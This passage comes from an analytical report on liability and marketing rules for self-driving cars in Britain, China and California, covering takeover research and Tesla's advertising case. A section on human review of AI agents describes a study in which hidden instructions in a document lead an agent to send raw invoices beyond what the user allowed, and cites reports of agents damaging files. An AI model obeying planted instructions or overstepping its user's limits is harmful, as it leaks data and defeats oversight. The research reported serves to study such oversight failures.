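Each offence carries up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Directors and managers are personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. The offences apply to conduct anywhere in the world, so a company can't avoid them by running its website from abroad. The transport secretary is responsible for enforcement and can ask a court to ban an advertisement or order a published correction, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). In California, the regulator responded to similar marketing by threatening Tesla's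 licences to make and sell cars.

None of these penalties compensates anyone the car injures. A conviction might help an insurer argue that the seller encouraged people to expect too much of the car, but the insurer would still have to bring its own claim.

### Why a disclaimer is not enough

A company that promotes an unauthorised car as "self-driving" commits the offence even if it adds that the car works "under human supervision". The government took this position in *Automated vehicles*, a 2025 consultation by its Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV).

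The government applies the same reasoning to true statements. A carmaker might say in a television advertisement for a car on sale that it has applied for authorisation to let the car drive itself. CCAV argues that viewers may not take in the exact meaning and may just associate the car with self-driving. The maker could use the same sentence in a press release about a car not yet on the market. A business can also advertise a "self-driving trial" to taxi passengers, who don't need to watch the road, but it can't offer "self-driving" trial software to people who already own its cars.

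This is the government's reasoning, though it builds on the offences the Law Commissions proposed. The commissions had concluded that existing law gave too little protection. They wanted to ban the terms most likely to make drivers think they needn't pay attention, and to have the broader offence cover other confusing language.

Some evidence suggests that small print doesn't work. In research on the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, drivers understood the passages on automated vehicles when they read them closely. But participants said they rarely looked at the Code in daily life, and a driving instructor said drivers seldom engage fully with manufacturers' instructions. CCAV concludes from the research that media, advertising and branding do more to shape people's understanding. The car safety body Euro NCAP found in 2020 that Tesla's handbook described Autopilot's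 limits correctly while the promotional material suggested automation.

Many drivers are confused about driving automation. In a 2022 survey by Thatcham Research, a motor insurers' research centre, 52% of 2,000 British car owners believed they could already buy a car that drives itself, including 77% of those aged 17 to 25. A survey of 1,567 car owners in seven countries, published in 2018, found that only 51% thought they would be liable for a crash while using assisted driving. These surveys don't show how much of the confusion comes from advertising, so they can't show how much a ban on certain words would reduce it.

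Disclaimers may still matter under section 79. A seller that avoids the protected terms can argue that its warnings prevented any confusion, or that they were part of taking all reasonable precautions. The strength of these arguments will depend on the whole advertisement, and no court has yet considered them.

### The list of terms

The government has protected eight terms and their grammatical variations:

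- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

The Law Commissions had suggested a shorter list of "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle". They thought protecting "automated" by itself would go too far, because carmakers use it for many features, from gearboxes to windscreen wipers. They suggested that the government could add "autonomous" or "automated driving" later, especially if research showed that these terms misled consumers.

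The draft of the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* that accompanied the 2025 consultation already included all eight terms. However, it restricted "automated" and "autonomous" only when they described "a vehicle as a whole". The final version also covers descriptions of a vehicle's overall driving functionality or capability, as Osborne Clarke explain in *Advertising and Marketing* (2026). The draft might have allowed a slogan such as "autonomous capability for your commute", which doesn't describe the whole car, but the final rules probably cover it. Sellers can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

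Respondents to the consultation strongly supported restricting the terms, according to Morgan Lewis. ITS UK (2025), an industry body for transport technology, agreed in principle but warned that protected terms could add to the confusion, noting that self-driving vehicles will arrive in stages, with different abilities, and that people will also encounter them as buses, taxis and goods vehicles. The worry is reasonable, because a car that may drive itself only in motorway jams can be advertised as "self-driving" once authorised, and its buyers could misunderstand where they may look away.

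The Act deals with part of this problem through the operating limits in each authorisation and the requirement for a clear transition demand. The government responded to concerns about ordinary car parts by not restricting the names of individual features. It also expected the regulations to have no significant effect on business. That may be optimistic for companies with a protected term in a product name, since Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), advise sellers to review model names, websites and the text on in-car screens.

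Others wanted a longer list, but *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the government declined to add "robotaxi" and "AI driver" and left them to the confusion offence. The government took a similar approach to brand names. The consultation mentions concerns about Tesla's "Autopilot" and lists names such as Ford's "BlueCruise" and Nissan's "ProPILOT", but suggests that a company might be able to use them without misleading anyone. A prosecutor challenging one of these names will have to show that the marketing as a whole was likely to confuse drivers.

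"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a much clearer case because it combines a protected term with the kind of caveat the government has rejected. Tesla could hardly use the name to sell an unauthorised car in Britain once the offence takes effect. Tesla has since renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*. Salisbury links the change to winning regulatory approval in the EU and Britain, so the new name isn't good evidence that the threat of prosecution has worked.

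### What is in force in late 2026

Ministers signed the list of terms into law on 1 July 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 7 January 2027, according to the UK Parliament's timeline of the *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026*. Morgan Lewis expects the confusion offence to start on the same day. Nobody can have been prosecuted for either offence yet.

| Part of the law | Position in December 2026 |
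|---|---|
| 2018 rule that the insurer pays first | In force, but only for cars the government has listed or authorised as self-driving |
| Wider offences of tampering with vehicle software and fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Both marketing offences | Due to start on 7 January 2027 |
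| Authorisation, the authorised self-driving entity and user immunity | Not in force; the government is aiming for the second half of 2027 |

The transport secretary almost certainly hasn't authorised any vehicle. The Act forbids authorisation until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026. Until authorisation begins, the government can list self-driving cars under the 2018 Act, and sellers may use the protected terms for listed cars, but the list appears to be empty. For now, a person in Britain who looks away from the road because a seller said it was safe has no special immunity.

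The passenger permits haven't changed this. London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology and takes bookings through Uber, runs under ordinary private hire licences that require a human driver, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. As of September 2026, nobody had used the new permit route for driverless services.

Ordinary consumer law already applies to sellers who exaggerate what their automation can do. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business for false or misleading claims without going to court first, up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It can also order the business to compensate consumers, which could help people who paid for a feature that doesn't work as advertised.

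## China: makers answer for violations while the system drives

In August 2026 China's legislature took up a bill that would hold a car's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the car is driving itself. Britain's Act, by contrast, doesn't transfer the offence to the company. The Chinese bill contains no rule making carmakers pay for crashes, although some English headlines implied that it did.

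### The pilot and the first permits

At the end of 2023 four Chinese ministries opened a pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars on public roads. They put the main responsibility for accidents on the "use entity", the organisation that runs the cars in the pilot, and required liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000), according to *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, a report by 武 (2026) for the business news outlet Yicai. That would cover the injured motorcyclist's €200,000 three times over. But the use entity can be a fleet operator rather than the carmaker, and an operator that had to pay for an accident caused by bad software would have to recover the money from the maker.

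The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025. Changan's car could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. A car from Arcfox, a BAIC brand, could drive itself on expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both had to stay in a single lane on designated roads, and companies rather than private owners ran them.

Almost everyone else with an automated car in China has to supervise it. In 2026, 70.5% of passenger cars had Level 2 systems, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The Supreme People's Court confirmed in February 2026 that drivers of these cars remain responsible. Its guiding case, which sets a standard for lower courts, concerned a man who relied on the technology while drunk and asleep, according to AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible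 despite autonomous technology* (2026).

### The mandatory safety standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether its user can take over. The maker must keep a safety file, inform and train users, and submit the system to track, road and simulation tests. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide.

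Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese carmakers' association, told Yicai that the mandatory standards already make the maker mainly responsible for the safety of an active Level 3 system. But like the UN regulation that Mercedes had to meet, the standards don't set up a compensation scheme.

### What the draft law passes to the maker

The bill, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*, is a full revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Nine of its 170 articles cover automated driving. Article 95 defines an automated car as one that performs the whole driving task within its operating limits. The ordinary rules apply when the automated driving function is off, and they always apply to a car that has only driver assistance.

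Under Article 97, if a violation occurs while the function is active, the manufacturer or importer must "accept handling" of it, the usual Chinese phrase for going through the penalty process. The company has to prove any claim that the automated function had nothing to do with the violation. If the car runs a red light, for example, the police don't need to work out why the software missed the signal. The maker could presumably show that its software was irrelevant if the violation was a user not wearing a seat belt.

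The penalties may be trivial for a carmaker. The draft sets fines of 50 to 200 yuan for most driving violations, rising to 500 yuan in serious cases, although 200-yuan fines for the same mistake by 100,000 cars would total 20 million yuan. Human drivers also collect penalty points and can lose their licences, but a company has no driving licence. The draft contains no separate scale of fines for makers and leaves the details of handling these violations to the police ministry and other departments. Regulators' power under Article 101 to suspend or ban an unsafe system is a much bigger threat to makers.

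The automated-driving chapter contains little about the user's role. It does not require the user to respond to a takeover request, set a minimum warning time or explicitly permit the user to look away. The general ban on drivers watching videos has no exception for Level 3. A user could argue that the system was the driver, but German and British users have clearer rules to rely on.

The bill had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and public comments closed on 26 September. The agenda for the legislature's session of 2 to 6 November, published in 法治日报's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026), did not include it. In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer, which follows Chinese legislation, expects the bill to pass after three readings. It is therefore unlikely to pass before 2027, and the text could change.

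### Who compensates the victim

Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, presents the bill as an answer to who is responsible when a "traffic violation or crash occurs". But Article 97 covers only the violation, and compensation falls under Articles 91 and 93, which apply to every car.

The compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit of currently about 200,000 yuan. Who pays the rest depends on who was hit. Between motor vehicles, including motorcycles, the party at fault pays. A pedestrian or cyclist who did nothing wrong can claim from the "motor vehicle side". If a defect caused the crash, the maker and seller owe compensation "according to law", which means ordinary product liability.

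The motorcyclist's losses of €200,000 are roughly 1.6 million yuan, so compulsory insurance would leave about 1.4 million unpaid. To recover the rest, the rider must show that somebody was at fault or that the car was defective. The user may have done nothing wrong, and the draft doesn't specify whose fault counts when software was driving. A court might attribute the software's error to the vehicle's side and make the owner pay, or it might require the rider to prove a defect. A decision that the maker must answer for a traffic violation would be useful evidence, but the rider would still have to bring a claim.

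Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that rules built around a driver's mistakes no longer fit when the system is driving, and that pursuing the driver after an accident is then inappropriate (刘, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). He thinks the violation rule suits the technology. His argument applies at least as well to compensation, for which the draft has no equivalent rule.

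On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court gave lower courts guidance on AI disputes that left compensation under existing laws and confirmed that victims of a defective car can claim from its maker or seller. If a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's carelessness together cause the harm, the victim can claim from both, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). The article of the Civil Code that the court cites normally divides compensation by share of responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined. For example, the victim might have to collect 70% from the driver and 30% from the maker.

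Courts may also order makers to produce complete records of what the system did. This power could help victims of software defects more than the violation rule does. The government could still use insurance to change who pays. Article 99 requires it to write rules for compulsory insurance on automated cars, and those rules could raise the coverage limit or make carmakers contribute to the premiums.

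### When the system switches off just before impact

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi's timeline, the car's Level 2 system was driving at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle, sounded a warning and began to slow down. The driver took control about a second later. The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning.

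A person was therefore driving at the moment of impact, though the system had driven the car into the emergency. The timing of the handover changes little at Level 2, where the driver is responsible throughout, but at Level 3 it could determine who is responsible for the crash. 武 reports that the Chinese car industry thinks regulators still need to clarify cases where automated driving exits just before an accident.

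The draft has no special rule for a system that shuts off just before a crash. Article 97 applies while the function is active, and Article 95 treats a car with the function off as an ordinary car. Read literally, these articles would hold a person responsible for the violation if the system shut off one second before the car hit a motorcycle, even if that person had been told it was safe to look away. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres in that second, which isn't enough to stop even if the person brakes instantly. British law avoids this result by keeping the user immune until the transition period has ended.

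The literal reading has two reasonable answers. The police could find that the violation, such as following too closely, happened while the system was still on. And a compensation claim depends on what caused the crash rather than on who had control at the end, so a court could treat the system's sudden exit without adequate warning as a defect in itself.

Most systems switch off when the driver brakes or turns the wheel hard, so a late exit may result from the driver reacting to danger at the last moment rather than from a trick by the maker. In 2022 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. A count of only the crashes with the system on at impact would miss many of these.

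Since January 2026, China's standard GB 44497-2024 has required Level 3 and Level 4 cars to record operating and event data. A separate standard covers crash recorders. Together, the records should establish when the system was active and when it stopped. GB 44721-2026 adds requirements for how a system exits, and the draft law would let police obtain the data. Even a perfect log would not settle who should be liable when the driver had one second to take over.

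China could simply presume that the system was still driving for a fixed period, say ten seconds, after it switched off. NHTSA already uses a fixed look-back period for crash reports, which companies must file if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The presumption would sometimes apply to a maker whose customer took over calmly and then drove badly. But Article 97 already lets makers prove that the automated function was irrelevant, and the same log would provide the evidence.

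### What sellers may say

The Anhui crash led the government to tighten its rules. In April 2025 the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do. Press reports of the meeting said that carmakers could no longer advertise it with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". They were to state the level of automation and the system's limits instead.

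Article 102 of the draft law requires makers of automated cars to train owners, disclose the operating limits truthfully and avoid advertising that conflicts with those limits. Zheng expects this to stop companies from blurring the line between assistance and automation. But a company that sells only Level 2 cars doesn't make "automated cars" as the draft defines them, so the article doesn't clearly cover the most dangerous exaggeration, calling a Level 2 car self-driving. Unlike Britain's marketing offences, the rule also carries no specific penalty in the draft.

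Other measures fill part of the gap. The Supreme People's Court's guidance covers both kinds of car and tells judges to support consumers who sue over misleading claims about a car's automation level. In August 2026 four agencies began a year of inspections that include checking whether makers' marketing matches what their cars can do. A separate mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*.

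### BYD's parking promise

In July 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, went beyond what the law required and promised to cover losses that occur while its cars are parking themselves. The promise applied to cars in China with its "God's Eye" driver-assistance system. Owners could take a claim to BYD's after-sales service instead of their own insurer, so the claim would not raise their next premium.

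BYD's promise is much more useful than Volvo's 2015 pledge, which named no product a customer could buy and no way to file a claim. A BYD owner with a scraped bumper knows which function and country the promise covers, and whom to call. The promise also applies without proof of a defect, which the narrower versions of the Mercedes promise require.

The promise's value in a dispute would depend on its detailed conditions. An owner might press the brake halfway through a manoeuvre, park with a dirty camera or ignore a warning. BYD would then have to decide, using data it controls, whether its system had caused the damage. BYD does not appear to have published figures on how many claims it has received or refused. A pedestrian injured by the car is not a party to the promise, and would still claim from the owner's insurer or sue.

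Such an offer costs little when it covers only parking, because low speeds keep most claims small. As an invented example, suppose one car in a hundred has a parking scrape each year that BYD must cover, at 3,000 yuan each. The promise would cost 30 yuan per car per year, or 30 million yuan for a million cars. The same promise for motorway driving would expose BYD to claims for deaths and serious injuries.

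GB 44721-2026 excludes automated parking, and the ministry was consulting on separate mandatory parking standards until 19 December 2026. BYD took on the cost of parking damage before regulators had set a mandatory safety standard for automated parking. If the law treats the parking system as driver assistance, the driver is still responsible for any traffic violation, even when BYD pays for the repair.

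## Experiments on product names, warnings and attention

The German, British and Chinese rules rest on assumptions about how people behave. Punishing a driver for missing a takeover request assumes that the driver could have responded in time, and banning words such as "self-driving" assumes that words change what drivers do. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that people are unreliable supervisors of automation that rarely fails, and that flattering descriptions of it make them overconfident. The evidence that a flattering name slows their reactions in an emergency is much weaker.

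### How long drivers take to resume control

In a typical takeover experiment, someone sits in a driving simulator and reads or talks on the phone until a takeover request sounds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on such handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually a small turn of the wheel or a press of the brake.

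In one large set of results, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Distraction sometimes delays drivers less than traffic does. In one experiment, a phone conversation added less than half a second to young drivers' takeover times, while dense traffic added almost a full second. In another, younger people who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and older people took 4.3. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a warning designed around the average driver will be too short for them.

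Drivers can respond quickly to a warning and still respond badly. In one study, drivers given five seconds' warning responded after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds responded after 2.9. But very short warnings tend to make people overreact and drive worse. Even a seven-second warning, which researchers often test, can leave drivers with a poor idea of what is around them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also cites experiments in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings got their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not take over any more safely.

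In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning time was almost nine seconds, about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. The ten seconds in the UN regulation are therefore about right for a typical driver but may be too few for a slow one. In the earlier example of a crash six seconds after the request, a typical driver would have begun to brake or steer but might not yet have been driving well. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

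Simulator results can be misleading. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average. But manufacturers' test drivers presumably pay more attention than an owner reading the news.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

Drivers using Level 2 automation often get no takeover request, but many take over anyway. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads, then excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and other planned manoeuvres. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off.

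In 2,031 cases the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover. These results strengthen the case for presuming that a system was still driving for a few seconds after it switched off. They don't show that people drove worse than the software, since a car takes time to slow down.

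The recordings come from cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, so many of the drivers are probably enthusiasts. The recordings also include only drivers who took over, which leaves out anyone who never looked up.

In the American government study *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), 96 people drove Level 2 cars on a test track, sometimes while texting or watching videos. A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel. Midway through, the researchers staged an emergency in which the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. Thirteen drivers had done nothing after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in.

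Nearly all the drivers who reacted unusually were paying attention and waiting to see whether the car would deal with the problem. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have flagged them. A driver supervising automation has to decide when to stop trusting it, and can decide too late even while watching the road closely.

Trouble-free driving seems to make that decision harder. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), 90 people drove a Level 2 Cadillac on a quiet motorway for about half an hour. Among those whose training had stressed the system's limits, 27% believed before the drive that it would slow down for a sharp bend if they had set the speed too high. It would not, but 62% believed this after the drive. An earlier study cited in the AAA report followed 15 drivers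 for two months and found that they tended to forget limitations they had never encountered.

An owner whose car has worked perfectly for three years is probably a worse supervisor than anyone in these experiments. This is an extrapolation, because it is impractical for researchers to wait three years for a failure.

### What names and descriptions change

The best-known evidence on names is a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names of Level 2 systems then on sale, without mentioning the brand or describing the system.

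IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. More people also thought it safe to text or read a book with "Autopilot", though only 6% thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the other systems. A name can also lead people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't require hands on the wheel, yet at most a third of the people asked about it thought letting go was safe.

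The survey measured the beliefs of people who had mostly never driven such a car. The AAA Foundation's experiment also measured behaviour. Its researchers covered the Cadillac's logos and told half the participants that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was "DriveAssist". Both groups received the same accurate safety information. But the AutonoDrive materials emphasised convenience and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video rushed through the system's limits in a flat voice.

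After the training, 88 of the 90 participants across the two groups correctly answered that they had to keep watching the road, but the groups differed in what they thought the car could do and in how they sat.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believed, after driving, that the system responds to vehicles at its sides | 56% | 16% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |
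| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel after an unexpected handover | 23% | 6% |

This system allows hands-free driving, so the time drivers spent with their hands off the wheel shows confidence rather than misuse. The AutonoDrive group also said they were more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. That is more worrying, but the researchers didn't observe them doing either.

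The last row looks the most alarming, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety lists it among the key findings in its fact sheet. But the statistical test in the full report, which used a cut-off of four seconds, found no significant effect of branding (p = 0.22). If branding had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five. That part of the analysis included only 76 drivers, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

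Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether descriptions affect how drivers handle emergencies. Russell and colleagues also varied what they told drivers to expect. Drivers told to expect a more capable system had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time just before the staged emergency, though the plausible range runs from one to nine times. They were not measurably slower to deal with the emergency. In a German simulator study of Level 3 driving, by contrast, people who had read trust-promoting material looked away more, responded more slowly to a critical takeover and were more likely to crash. Descriptions clearly change drivers' beliefs and seem to change their posture, but it is still unknown whether they cause crashes on real roads.

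Nobody appears to have replicated the survey or the AAA experiment in 2025 or 2026. The journal article *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* reports on the same 90 drivers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The AAA experiment also changed the name and the description together, so it can't show how much effect the name had by itself. It is therefore better evidence for Britain's offence of confusing communications, which depends on the whole message, than for the ban on particular words. The results also count against sellers, because many people in the AutonoDrive group recognised that the name oversold the system, but the group still held more false beliefs. Drivers can be overconfident without feeling deceived, which weakens Tesla's argument in California that no consumer testified to being misled.

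### Whether warnings, training and monitoring help

Everyone in the AAA experiment had received accurate warnings, and Super Cruise's camera checked throughout that they faced the road. Even with both safeguards, the groups in the table differed by 11 percentage points in hands-off time and by 40 points in how many held a false belief that could lead to a side collision. The camera may well have prevented worse results, but no group drove without it for comparison.

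Training can make drivers less ready to take over. Participants who learned about the system from an in-person demonstration were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds of the unexpected handover, a statistically significant result. They had watched the car drive itself without trouble, as people do on a dealer's test drive.

Instructional videos are popular but may not teach drivers what they most need to know. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, people who watched videos felt more familiar with the technology than people who only read the manual. Participants generally understood what the systems were for but were less sure about alerts and appropriate use. These results cast some doubt on the value of the video that Mercedes owners in California must watch.

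Another IIHS study tested whether training helped people understand the dashboard display of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Half of the 80 volunteers first received a short lesson on the icons. Unlike most of the others, many of them could then tell when the car had stopped steering, but they often couldn't explain why. The lesson didn't help people understand that the car had failed to detect a distant vehicle. The E-Class's Level 2 system was called Drive Pilot, a name Mercedes later reused for its Level 3 system.

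Attention monitoring is more promising because it doesn't depend on what drivers remember. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a good system should detect whether the driver is facing the road and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. Fortune (2024) reported that none of the 14 systems in the March 2024 tests met all the monitoring requirements, although Ford's came close. Carmakers have had time to improve their systems since then. According to TechSpot, Tesla, for example, used to rely on drivers moving the steering wheel periodically and now uses a cabin camera.

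How the steering works may also matter. Some systems stay on when the driver steers a little. Owners of cars with such systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a pickup with a trailer, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Their actual driving was not observed.

A scare also restores some attention. After the staged emergency in the Russell study, in which the car nearly crashed, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road fell only modestly, by about 3 percentage points overall and by 8 points while a video was playing.

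### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents stop and ask the user before doing something with consequences, such as sending a file. The user's job then resembles that of a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to let the system work and catch the rare mistake.

People who review an AI agent's actions miss many of the unsafe ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor, and the recipient and file name both look fine.

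| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers caught 45% of the unsafe actions with the ordinary prompt and 76% with the best display, though the best display's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. Real users might do better because their own money or data is at stake, or worse because they won't expect every second request to be dangerous. Someone who approves 100 actions a day would spend about 55 minutes reviewing them with the best display, compared with 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt.

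Letting users write their own rules doesn't seem to solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. About 40% of the excessive actions went through when people were asked to approve each action, compared with about 60% when they first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money.

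Most of the rules were set to "ask", and people usually said yes when prompted. They saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything (about 11 instead of 18), so prompt fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. Some may also not have minded the extra actions, which the study still counts as failures.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent slightly more often, so approving fewer actions isn't necessarily careless. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much like the driver of a car with Level 2 automation.

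*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. These figures don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people don't report the times it causes no damage.

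Some of the driving research probably applies to AI agents too. Drivers looked at the road more after a scare, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users similarly grant an agent fewer permissions after seeing it make mistakes. A more reliable agent makes fewer of the mistakes that remind users to be careful. Users can also be unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

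The takeover times don't apply to approvals, because an agent can wait overnight for an answer and a car cannot. A driver who looks up will also usually see the motorcycle, while a reviewer who carefully reads an ordinary prompt may find nothing wrong with it. A seller's argument that a careful user would have caught the mistake is therefore weaker for an agent than for a car, at least if the prompt left out the facts that mattered.

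How an agent's name affects its users is still unknown. Nobody appears to have given two groups the same agent, told one group that the agent needs no review and the other to check every action, and counted the mistakes each group missed. Any company that sells agents could run this experiment cheaply.

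## California's case against Tesla's advertising

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by calling its Level 2 driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV had to show that the names would mislead a reasonable consumer, but not that they had caused a crash. Proving that would have been difficult because the experiments provide little evidence about crashes. Tesla paid no fine and kept its licences. It dropped the name "Autopilot", added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", and sued to overturn the finding.

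### The accusations

Complaints about Tesla's marketing began years before the case. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), two American consumer groups, asked the DMV to investigate, arguing that Tesla's cars weren't autonomous under California law's definition and that it was illegal to suggest otherwise. In a second letter, they complained that neither the DMV nor the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising nationally, had acted, and they blamed Tesla's claims for three deaths (Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, 2019). The DMV opened an investigation in May 2021.

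The California DMV filed two complaints against Tesla on 28 July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022). The department's own summary, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), dates the accusations to November 2023. That later filing was an amended complaint, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, and the case's formal title refers to a "First Amended Accusation".

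The DMV objected to the two names and to some of the text around them. Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", a phrase already in the 2022 complaint (CarExpert, *Tesla mislead customers with Autopilot claims, says California regulator*). Tesla also told buyers on the site that they would only need to "get in and tell your car where to go", and that if they gave no destination, the car would choose one from their calendar. No Tesla on sale could make these trips without a driver watching the road.

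California bans car makers and dealers from making untrue or misleading statements in their advertising. A separate state regulation forbids anyone to advertise a car as autonomous if it doesn't meet the official definition, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD* explains. A more specific law, Senate Bill 1398, took effect in January 2023. It forbids makers and dealers to name or market a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself. It also requires them to give the buyer a notice describing what the feature can and can't do. The law doesn't ban particular words, so it is closer to Britain's offence of confusing communications than to Britain's list of protected terms. The advertisements in the Tesla case dated from 2021 and 2022, before Senate Bill 1398 took effect.

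Tesla asked for the case to be dismissed. In June 2024, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, refused without ruling on the merits (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

### What a reasonable consumer would believe

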